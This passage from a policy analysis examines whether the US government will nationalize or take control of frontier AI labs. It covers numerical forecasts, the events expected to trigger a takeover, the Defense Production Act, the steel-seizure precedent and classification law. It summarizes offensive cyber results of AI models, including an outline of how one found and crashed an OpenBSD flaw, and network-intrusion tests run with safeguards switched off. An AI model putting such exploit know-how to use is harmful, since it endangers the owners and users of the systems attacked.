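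A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn also mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence, which The Cairo Review essay interprets as early contingency planning. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders recommend public ownership if investors abandon the two companies. The government used public ownership to rescue General Motors in 2009.

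### Numerical forecasts

The most careful estimate comes from *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025), which reports on a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. Participants assumed that an American developer would, by the end of 2035, build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, and estimated the probability that a project led by the US government would build and acquire it. The average estimate was 34%, with 28% among the forecasters and 40% among the policy experts. The average 90% confidence interval ran from 11% to 61%.

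A project counted as government-led only if officials decided when to start and stop developing the model and the government acquired the finished model so that it could decide how to use it. Neither a presidential power to halt training nor a law requiring the company to hand over a copy would be enough by itself.

The participants divided the 34% among five forms of project:

| Form of government project | Probability |
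|---|---|
| Several labs working together under government leadership | 14% |
| One company working under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| A government lab | 4% |
| A private project that the government nationalizes partway through | 4% |
| One company that the government legally compels to build the system | 3% |

They preferred a consortium partly because the government would not want to favor one company over its competitors. Government labs scored low because they are far behind industry in talent and computing power.

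If a government project builds the system, participants saw a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control it. Multiplying this by the 34% chance of a government project gives roughly a 16% chance of a project run by security agencies, if an American developer reaches the threshold by 2035. That is much lower than Aschenbrenner's confident tone suggests, even though the workshop allowed several more years than he did.

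But 16% is too low as an estimate of all possible takeovers, because the workshop's figures would count a seizure the day after a company finished its model as a private success, even if security agencies controlled the model from then on. Three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire an AI system after a company had finished it, once officials understood its strategic importance. Four thought the threshold might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government could organize a project.

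Anderson-Samways and Delaney also compared AI with 35 earlier American innovations. The government led 78% of the very expensive projects on their list, but only 23% of the notable AI developments. Weighting their five categories equally gave a 59% chance of a government project. The participants raised their estimates somewhat when they saw the historical figures, but their final estimates were close to their original ones. They may have been right to give the figures little weight, because private investors now fund AI on a scale that once required a government.

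Questions on prediction markets and forecasting sites have been less precise. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a 2025 question about whether Washington would take control of an American AI company or project by the end of 2028 stood at 20% late that year, with 82 forecasters. A separate Metaculus question, cited by Anderson-Samways and Delaney, gave a 13% chance that a "government project" would develop transformative AI. On Manifold, where people bet play money, *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* stood at 23% in 2025. Government control without ownership would also count as nationalization in that market.

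The highest figure comes from the betting exchange Kalshi, where a contract pays out if the US government takes "operational control" of a privately owned AI business or project by the end of 2029. Octagon AI recorded a price of 40% in the spring of 2026, but only 419 contracts had traded, too few for the price to show much about informed opinion. The price fell nine points on April 16 and regained them two days later, with no event to explain either move. All these prices predate the June order to Anthropic.

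The markets also use different definitions of a takeover. Another Manifold question, *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, includes federal licenses for large training runs and mandatory security clearances among its criteria. Someone could expect both and still think the government is very unlikely to ever run OpenAI. None of these questions separates control by security agencies from control by civilian ones.

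### The forecasts compared

| Forecast | Who acts | By what means | When | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Project | Congress, the Pentagon and the leading labs | Defense contracts and a merger of the labs | By the end of 2028 | 2028 ends without a government AGI project |
| Soft nationalization | Various agencies | Rules, contracts, clearances and board seats | As threats appear | Controls shrink as AI becomes more powerful, or the government buys a leading lab without trying milder measures |
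| Expanding contract | The White House and the Pentagon, with the leading company | Contract terms, then a joint committee | Late 2026 to October 2027 | AI does most AI research, but the company still makes the decisions alone |
| Staged escalation | The White House, security agencies and the Commerce Department | Reporting, conditions on release, then secret work | Mainly the late 2020s | The government seizes a lab without a crisis or a failure of milder controls |
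| Government-led project, at 34% | The government, most likely with several labs | Most likely a consortium | By 2035 | No single outcome, since 34% allows for either result |
| Late acquisition | The government | Acquisition of a finished model | After a company builds it | Officials understand the model's importance but leave it under company control for years |

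## The events that forecasters expect to trigger a takeover

Most of these forecasts depend on a trigger, meaning an event or a level of AI ability that pushes officials to put security agencies in charge. Forecasters name eight main triggers. They say less about why a trigger would lead officials to choose the NSA or the Pentagon over a civilian regulator, though a response led by a civilian regulator would be regulation rather than a takeover.

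### Eight triggers

Aschenbrenner and the Cairo Review essay both expect a new AI ability in hacking or biology to alarm Washington. The essay adds that the alarm would be greater if the developer admitted that general release was unsafe. A hacking scare would probably strengthen the NSA, which breaks into foreign networks and so can judge how useful a model would be to an attacker. According to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, the Trump administration has largely spared the NSA from steep cuts, but it has cut the staff of the NSA's main civilian counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), by a third and forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials. A biology scare would less clearly strengthen a security agency, because much of the government's expertise on disease is in civilian health agencies. In either field, the trigger has occurred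 once outside testers confirm that a model lets people do serious harm that they could not do before.

Proof that a rival state has stolen model weights would lead more directly to the security agencies. Aschenbrenner and AI 2027 both expect Chinese spying to help bring the US government into the labs. Catching foreign spies is the job of the FBI and the intelligence agencies, and no civilian regulator has the sources to do it. *America's Superintelligence Project* describes the labs as almost certainly penetrated already, but that is a suspicion rather than proof. An indictment would count as proof, as would a foreign model with the same weights as an American one.

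A third possible trigger is that AI starts to automate AI research. The forecasters' workshop set the threshold for this at a tenfold speed-up. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner imagines officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because safety tests look ambiguous, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Whoever makes that decision needs to see the intelligence, and this favors a security agency.

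The Cairo Review essay also expects a "geopolitical shock" to push Washington toward tighter control. This could be a Chinese breakthrough, a large loophole that gives Chinese labs computing power abroad, or evidence that a rival has integrated frontier models into its armed forces. Intelligence agencies would probably learn of it first and could keep the evidence secret. A shock from a rival can also lead to civilian rather than military control. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Congress gave much of the American space program to NASA, a new civilian agency. A breakthrough should count as a trigger only if it shows up in independent tests or in intelligence that the government publishes.

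Military dependence on a private model would, almost by definition, bring in the Pentagon. According to the essay, if commanders rely on the model to choose targets or warn of an attack, the state will demand guaranteed access and the right to override the company. The armed forces are dependent once they can't switch suppliers without losing an important ability.

Dependence also makes a company's refusal to serve the state more serious. The essay predicts that officials facing a refusal, or an employee revolt against defense work, would look for legal tools instead of waiting for the market to solve the problem. The Pentagon would lead because the dispute is with its own supplier. A refusal is easy to recognize, but the Pentagon can buy from a competitor if one offers a model of similar quality.

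Officials might also learn of a major training run too late, or find that they cannot evaluate the result themselves. This is the weakest case for a security takeover, because the obvious remedy is a reporting rule, which the Commerce Department was preparing to administer under Biden. Outsiders would know that officials had been surprised only if the officials admitted it.

The last trigger is a catastrophe that AI helped to cause, such as an epidemic or a devastating cyberattack. The Cairo Review essay includes it among the conditions for outright nationalization. In an emergency, power tends to go to whoever can act the same day, and the military has the staff and the chain of command to do so. Investigators might need months to establish how much of the harm was due to AI.

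### Claude Mythos Preview

The prediction that AI hacking ability would trigger a takeover had its first serious test on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it would not release to the public. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't know about, in every major operating system and web browser.

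Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model, in a short paragraph, to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed at what might be wrong and ran the program to check. It found one flaw that had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When two computers exchange data, OpenBSD keeps a list of the pieces that the other side has not yet confirmed receiving. An attacker could send a confirmation containing a number about two billion away from the expected range. The subtraction used to compare numbers then overflowed, so OpenBSD treated one number as both too low and too high. It deleted the only entry on its list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed. Anyone who could connect to the machine could crash it remotely. The thousand runs that found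 this flaw and several dozen others cost less than $20,000.

Starting from known flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way to run their own code on someone else's machine and had a working attack the next morning. Carlini and colleagues had not trained the model to do this. The skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which every leading lab is working on, so other companies were likely to reach the same point soon. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model for a small set of customers.

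Outsiders could check only some of this, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and Anthropic kept the details secret until software makers fixed them. Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. The best independent evidence came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Its test The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and the institute later reported that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. The test networks were small and undefended, and the model began with access to them.

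Anthropic limited access because attackers can use a flaw as soon as they find it, whereas defenders have to repair it and get the repair to every user. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave access to large technology companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic had been discussing the model with US officials, but no law required it to limit access.

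The Cairo Review essay argues that a lab that withholds a model as too dangerous to release has already conceded the main premise of state control, which is that some models can't be treated as ordinary products. That is true, but Anthropic's restraint also supports the opposite conclusion, since a company that withholds a dangerous model by choice gives the government less reason to take over the decision.

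### What officials did, and in what order

The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street leaders to the Treasury to make sure that banks knew of the danger and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* reports that the chief executives of five of the country's most important banks attended. Many bankers were already in Washington for another meeting, which made the gathering easier to arrange than the word "summons" suggests. The White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the gathering on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

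Within ten days, the administration was seeking wider government access to the model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross at the White House on April 17. Particle.news' *White House Hosts Anthropic CEO as U.S. Weighs Controlled Access to Mythos* adds that the White House budget office was considering a modified version for selected agencies, and that CISA and parts of the intelligence community had begun testing the model or had asked to. Because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year over the company's limits on military use, The Next Web's *Anthropic's Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House* forecast that any deal would leave the Pentagon out and go through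 civilian agencies.

Mythos had also alarmed Vice President JD Vance, partly because of a White House briefing. According to a news report carried by Sarkari Forms, a call in April, after that briefing, led to a "chaotic" response. The White House put Cairncross in charge and began to consider an executive order on oversight of the most advanced models. Officials also asked Anthropic to delay giving Mythos to more organizations. This was the government's first attempt to influence who could use the model, though Anthropic could have refused.

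The government's next steps were hesitant. According to the Cairo Review essay, the Commerce Department published its new testing agreements with developers in May and soon took the page down. Late that month the White House withdrew a draft order, and on June 2 Trump signed a slightly different one, which gave the NSA its role in assessing models. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the delay and the softer wording as signs of the technology industry's influence over the White House. Later in June the government compelled a developer to act for the first time, ordering Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5, the public version of a newer Mythos model.

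Aschenbrenner correctly predicted that officials would be frightened, and he was right about the likely cause and roughly right about the date. So far, he has been wrong about how they would respond. They briefed banks, asked a company for a favor and set up voluntary testing, which is much closer to the soft nationalization that Cheng and colleagues forecast. Anthropic published its findings, unlike the secretive company in AI 2027, and the Pentagon was not actively involved.

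None of these forecasts predicted that the Treasury and the Federal Reserve would act first. They acted first because banks are an obvious target for hackers, and by the same logic the health department could be the first to respond to an alarm about biology. A security agency gained a formal role eight weeks later, with the June order. Even then, Anthropic kept much of the control over who used its models. In October it opened three levels of access for security professionals, covering its most capable models, and judged the applications itself.

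### The December 2026 hacking results

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached a similar level to Mythos Preview in the British tests, and by the end of the year OpenAI's next generation had gone well beyond that level. On December 1, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave results from the hardest simulated network the institute had built.

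Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, it contained no deliberate weakness, so a model had to find a way through that the designers didn't know about. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the typical times and costs.

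| Model | Runs in which it compromised the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. The network had automated defenses, but no security team watched for intruders. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error also gave the models access to more internal systems than the institute had intended. They started inside the network, though without passwords. The lack of internet access made the task harder. The network was also smaller than most real ones, which left less to search but also fewer ways in. The results therefore don't show whether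 either model could break into a real bank and stay there unnoticed.

In the institute's tests, both Astra models treated the network as a research problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests. OpenAI judges that both models meet the threshold for its "Critical" cybersecurity rating, the highest level in its safety framework, and the institute considers that its results support this. A model qualifies if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The security firm Irregular still found limits in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, where GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the firm's "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol,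 but solved none of the "Elite" ones.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November anyway, with tighter safeguards, and limited the more permissive version to security professionals it had approved. If frightening hacking ability were enough to trigger a takeover, this model should have been more likely to trigger one than Mythos Preview. The British results were only days old in early December, so Washington could still react more strongly, but OpenAI had published its own rating two weeks before those results.

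### Which triggers have occurred

| Trigger | Position in December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Frightening ability in hacking | Occurred | Mythos Preview, then the Astra models |
| Frightening ability in biology | Unclear | No public demonstration has alarmed officials as Mythos Preview did |
| Stolen weights | Not proved | Suspicions about Chinese spies |
| Automated AI research | Partly occurred | Anthropic's models improve about 1.9 times as fast as before, well short of tenfold |
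| A rival's breakthrough | Not occurred | No Chinese lab has overtaken the American leaders |
| Military dependence | Partly occurred | The NSA reportedly uses Mythos, but other labs also sell to the government |
| A company's refusal | Occurred | Anthropic's limits on military use |
| A training run discovered too late | No known case | Anthropic was already talking to officials when it announced Mythos Preview |
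| Catastrophe | Not occurred | More AI-assisted attacks, but none on that scale |

The Pentagon responded to Anthropic's refusal by pushing the company away, which is close to the opposite of taking control of it. Weeks later, other parts of the government were asking for its newest model. A refusal can evidently put agencies at odds before it leads any of them to seize anything.

The Cairo Review essay raises the possibility that secret intelligence about Chinese access to Mythos was behind the order to suspend Fable 5, but calls this unlikely to have been the main reason. If it was, the theft trigger has already occurred, out of public view. A Chinese breakthrough could also have occurred without the public knowing.

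The evidence on catastrophe changed during the autumn. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Yet *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) found in September that attacks had not risen in line with the record number of software repairs. This was still true in early November, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), although the head of the NCSC was warning of an "unprecedented rise" in the coming months. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says that three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, and that the attackers used cheap open models and exploited only familiar weaknesses.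 Taking over the leading American labs would do little to stop such attacks, because the attackers don't need those labs' models.

### The problem of hindsight

Triggers are easy to find after the fact. Aschenbrenner's list of frightening demonstrations ends with "something else entirely", so his readers could say that Mythos Preview set off a government project if Washington starts one in 2028, or that it wasn't frightening enough if Washington doesn't. The Cairo Review essay has a related weakness as a forecast, because it appeared after Mythos Preview and the Fable 5 order and presents Mythos Preview as an early version of the first trigger it predicts.

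A longer list of triggers makes false signs of a takeover more likely. Suppose eight loosely defined triggers each have a 20% chance of seeming to occur in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one seems to occur is then 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. An observer who expects a takeover would find a sign of it in most years, whether or not one is coming. False signs are especially likely with automated research because it arrives gradually. The Cairo Review essay itself warns that there will be no single moment like the first atomic test and that nobody has clearly defined the threshold.

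*Against Aschenbrenner* draws on securitization theory, which holds that political actors construct security threats, in part by describing them as threats. On this view, no test score is a trigger by itself. Mythos Preview became one because Bessent, Powell and Vance treated it as an emergency, and other officials might have left it to software companies. This seems partly right, but it can make a forecast circular. If an event counts as a trigger only when officials respond to it, a forecast that triggers will produce a response can never be wrong.

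Forecasters can make their predictions testable by specifying the event, the agency, the action and the deadline in advance. For example, a forecaster could have predicted in November 2026 that if a government tester found a model able to compromise a hardened network without human help, the NSA would control access to that model within 90 days. The British results would have met that condition on December 1, so the deadline would have been March 1, 2027.

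## Laws for directing or seizing private companies

A president would need legal authority to give orders to a private AI company. The law mentioned most often is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to supply the Korean War. One of its seven original parts let the government requisition private property. According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let that part and three others expire in 1953. The remaining parts let the president direct a company's production, demand information from it and put money into it, but not take it over.

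### What the Defense Production Act allows

Title I lets the president require a company to accept a government order and fill it before its other orders. The Pentagon places hundreds of thousands of these "rated" orders a year, mostly for routine supplies. Suppose it wanted to run ten thousand copies of a model from Larkfield, the invented company from the ladder of control. With a rated order, the Pentagon would be served before the law firms and schools that use Larkfield's model, and would pay the normal price. An executive who willfully refused would risk a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison.

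The displaced customers would have little recourse, because the Act protects companies from damages for delays that result from obeying it. When military orders during the Vietnam War held up McDonnell Douglas's deliveries of jets to Eastern Air Lines, the airline sued and won at trial. A federal appeals court threw out the verdict in 1976, partly because of that protection.

Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, a much broader power than placing a single order. Officials could tell cloud companies to reserve 40% of their AI chips for defense work, or tell a chipmaker which lab to supply first. In AI 2027, the White House plans to use this power to give OpenBrain its rivals' data centers.

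The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) sets out two findings the president must make before controlling the general distribution of a material. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. The second is that the defense need can't be met in another way without seriously disrupting the civilian market. A modest need for chips probably wouldn't support the second finding, because the Pentagon could rent them. A project that needed most of the country's chips would support it more easily, so the legal case for controlling distribution gets stronger as the government's plans get bigger.

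Presidents have seldom used allocation since the early Cold War, though in April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country. The government monopoly on computing power that Hastings-Woodhouse describes would depend on allocation. She notes that the monopoly's feasibility is most disputed without approval from Congress and the courts.

Officials could also influence an AI company through its electricity supply, because data centers need enormous amounts of power. On December 4, 2026, the Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026) set up procedures for rated orders and allocation in the energy sector, based on the Energy Department's existing rules. The new rule isn't aimed at AI.

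Title III covers loans, purchases and subsidies, and recent presidents have used it freely. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York and up to $425 million for coal plants. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) complains that administrations of both parties keep widening the meaning of national defense. A meaning that covers a gas pipeline surely covers a model that can break into military networks. But companies rarely go to court to stop a subsidy, so these uses are weak evidence of how judges would treat an order that a company resisted.

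Title VII of the Act lets officials gather information through surveys, subpoenas and inspections of company records. They could demand the results of Larkfield's hacking tests, but it is less clear whether they could make Larkfield run a test it had not planned.

### Forcing a company to build or change a model

The hardest legal question is whether the Act can make a company produce a model it doesn't offer. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by a former frontier-lab engineer writing as jhallard, describes how the question might arise. The Pentagon demands access to an existing model without the company's usual restrictions, and gets it. It then finds that the model still refuses some military tasks, because training has built the refusals into its weights. Officials demand a retrained version, and the company replies that it has no such product.

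Larkfield's best defense would be the Commerce Department's regulations, which let a company reject a rated order for an item it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform. A company may also reject an order if the buyer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale, and Larkfield could argue that its ban on certain military uses is one of those terms.

The government could answer that the Act itself covers anyone the president finds "capable" of performing the order, and that Larkfield knows how to retrain its own model. It could also argue that a retrained model is still the same product, just as a truck painted green is still a truck. If the regulations didn't allow the order, the Commerce Department could try to rewrite them.

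The closest precedent is from March 2020, when President Trump used the Act to order General Motors to make ventilators, which it had never sold. But the company was already preparing to make them with a specialist manufacturer, and it accepted a contract, so no court had to decide whether it could have refused. jhallard points out that an order for a model would be harder to write than one for ventilators, because officials can't specify exactly what training should produce. Larkfield could also argue that deciding what its model will say is speech protected by the First Amendment.

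The Act also excludes employment contracts from its priority power. The president could order Larkfield to retrain the model, but couldn't use the Act to order a particular researcher to do the work. If the people who understood the model resigned, Larkfield might no longer be able to fill the order.

The government's case is therefore strong when it wants more of something Larkfield already sells, and much weaker when it wants something new. Even if the government won early, the benefit might not last, since jhallard expects a model obtained this way to fall behind the frontier within a quarter. To keep up, officials would have to win again for each new model. The Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February 2026 but took a different measure instead, so the strength of the government's case is still an open question.

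### The 2023 reporting rule

The government has used the Defense Production Act on AI developers as a group only once, when Biden's executive order of October 2023 invoked its power to require information from companies. Companies developing models above the order's computing threshold had to report their training plans, their test results, who held the models' weights, and how they protected those weights. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had begun compelling developers to report.

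In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports from companies that met certain thresholds. It expected no more than 15 companies to meet them. The department had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025.

Critics argued that Congress had granted the power to collect information from companies in order to study whether industry could supply the military, and that Biden was using it to regulate the safety of commercial software. The order was revoked before any court ruled on this argument. A later president could restore the reporting duty with another order, but would probably face the same objection.

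The reports required by the rule went to the Commerce Department, which shows that a defense law need not put a defense agency in charge.

### Whether the Act is still in force

As of December 5, 2026, the Act is in force, but most of it will expire on December 11 unless Congress extends it. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then extended it to January 30, 2026, later to September 30, and most recently to December 11. The latest extension was part of a stopgap spending law that the president signed in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

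That law also funds federal agencies until the same day. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that lawmakers were discussing another stopgap lasting until February or March. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that Senate majority leader John Thune took a first step on December 3 toward combining the stopgap with the annual defense policy bill. Congress has extended the Act before through both stopgaps and defense policy bills.

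According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies can't sign new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones while the Act has lapsed, but they can arguably still place rated orders under contracts that already carry a rating. An AI company with a large rated contract could therefore keep receiving priority orders after the Act expired.

Four provisions of the Defense Production Act never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). One of them lets the government arrange voluntary agreements among competitors and gives participants a defense against antitrust suits. The provision could matter for the merger of labs that Aschenbrenner predicts. It would help labs share security measures or coordinate defense work, but it doesn't let officials force anyone to join.

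A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would extend the expiring parts to September 2031. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April, but the Congressional Research Service found no Senate version as of August. The bill would limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That limit may be weaker than it seems, because presidents can declare national emergencies themselves, and dozens are usually in effect at once.

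### Seizure with and without Congress

The government has taken over whole industries before, and its legal authority has been much stronger when Congress had agreed in advance. A 1916 law allowed the president to take control of transportation systems in wartime. Woodrow Wilson used it to take over the railroads in December 1917, when railroad congestion was delaying war supplies. He put Treasury Secretary William McAdoo in charge, so a civilian ran the industry even during this wartime seizure. Congress then passed a second law that based the owners' compensation on their average earnings over the previous three years and required the government to return the railroads after the war, which it did in March 1920.

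On April 8, 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. No law authorized the seizure, and the companies sued. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 on June 2 that Truman had exceeded his powers, and the government gave the mills back.

Judges still rely on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case, which divides presidential power into three categories depending on what Congress has done. The examples in the last column apply these categories to Larkfield.

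| What Congress has done | The president's power | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized the action | At its strongest | A priority order for a model that Larkfield already sells |
| Neither authorized nor forbidden it | Uncertain, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" | Putting government supervisors inside Larkfield without a statute or its consent |
| Opposed it, openly or by implication | At its "lowest ebb" | Seizing Larkfield's data centers after Congress has rejected a bill to allow it |

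Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category. Congress had already passed laws on when the government could seize industrial property, and Truman had followed none of them. One of these, the requisition part of the Defense Production Act, expired the next year. Another, Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, is still in force. It lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or for atomic energy.

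Section 18 seems a poor fit for a general-purpose model with millions of civilian users. It might fit better if Larkfield had built a secret model only for the military and then refused to deliver it, though a court would still have to accept that software is among the "articles or materials" the law covers. Even so, a president's lawyers would much rather argue over the meaning of an old statute than defend a seizure without one.

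The steel case also suggests that a court might act too late to protect an AI company. The Supreme Court took eight weeks to rule, and the owners then got back the same mills they had lost. If officials copied Larkfield's weights on the first day, a judge could order them to delete the copies but could not easily make them forget what they had learned.

### The duty to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Courts usually measure this by market value. The government must also pay when it takes control of a company temporarily without taking ownership. After Franklin Roosevelt's administration seized coal mines in 1943 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Pewee Coal* that the government owed one small company for losses during federal control.

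An AI company's most valuable property is information, some of which the Constitution also protects. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property under the Fifth Amendment. If the government copied Larkfield's weights, Larkfield would still have its model, but it could claim compensation for losing exclusive control of it. That loss would be hard to price, since a rival might release a better model a month later.

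Having to pay compensation makes a takeover more expensive, but not illegal. When a law authorizes the taking, the owner usually has to hand over the property and sue for the money afterward. The expense is one reason Cheng and colleagues expect officials to prefer rules and contracts.

### Buying a stake

The government can avoid the problems of seizure by becoming a shareholder with the company's consent. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to take about 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion. Most of the money came from grants the government had already awarded Intel under a 2022 law to support American chipmaking. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so Intel's executives still decide what chips to make.

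A month earlier, the Pentagon had agreed to a deal that would make it the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which mines rare-earth metals. This deal is closer to the takeover forecasts because a security agency holds the shares. But the Pentagon wanted a reliable supply of magnets, and it got that mainly by promising to buy them at a guaranteed price.

In June 2026, Trump expressed interest in stakes in the leading AI companies, but no deal like Intel's had followed by early December. Intel had unpaid government grants that officials could convert into shares. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable grants, so the government would have to offer them something else, such as cash, large contracts or help with power and permits.

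Congress has started to set limits on these investments. *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026) reports that a Senate defense panel wants restrictions on the Pentagon's direct stakes, an oversight board and regular briefings. The House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would also set conditions on buying shares under that law. Such rules could slow a purchase but would also make it easier to defend in court, because they would show that Congress accepts the practice.

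### Bills that mention nationalization

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy and bar companies from deploying the most advanced models unless they took part. Violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

The program would also have to develop options for government oversight in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The bill lists "potential nationalization" among them, in the same words as Senator Blackburn's draft. The bill defines superintelligence more broadly than usual, including autonomous AI that only matches people at most tasks, provided it could also escape human control. Officials would study nationalization and report to Congress, which would have to pass another law before anyone could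 carry it out.

Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. Its sponsors could reintroduce it in the next Congress.

The testing program would change the government's powers more than the other part of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, because it would let the Energy Department keep a model off the market, the step called release control on the ladder. The department is a civilian agency that also builds the country's nuclear weapons. If Congress later chose nationalization, the department would already have staff who knew the companies' models.

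## Laws for making private research secret

Instead of taking a lab's property, the government could forbid the lab to tell anyone what it has discovered. Such an order would give officials considerable control over the research, because they could decide who may know about a method and therefore who can work on it. Whether the law allows this depends largely on who paid for the research.

### The limits of classification

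Officials classify most secrets under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. It applies only to information that is "owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control of" the US government. The information must also fall into one of several listed categories, such as weapons systems or cryptology, and an authorized official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do.

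Suppose an AI company, using its own money and chips, discovers how to train a model with a tenth of the usual computing power. The discovery might matter more to national security than most of what the Pentagon classifies. But the government didn't pay for it and doesn't own it, so officials can't classify it. They also can't just declare it to be under government "control", because the executive order on classification defines control as an agency's authority over information that originated with the agency. The order separately bars classifying basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security.

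Larkfield could even show the method to the NSA without losing ownership of it. The NSA could classify its own analysis because the government produced it, but Larkfield would still own its notes. To classify the method itself, officials would first have to buy it, or find legal authority to take it and pay compensation.

The ownership condition comes from an executive order, so a president could delete it without Congress. The new rule would then apply to people who had never promised to keep a secret, and a court would probably ask, as in the steel case, which statute allowed this. The espionage laws punish some disclosures of defense information, but prosecutors have used them mainly against spies and leakers, which would not describe a company publishing its own discovery.

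### Patent secrecy orders

Congress has made some exceptions to the ownership rule. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 extended a wartime power over patent applications into peacetime, and it covers inventions that the government had no part in.

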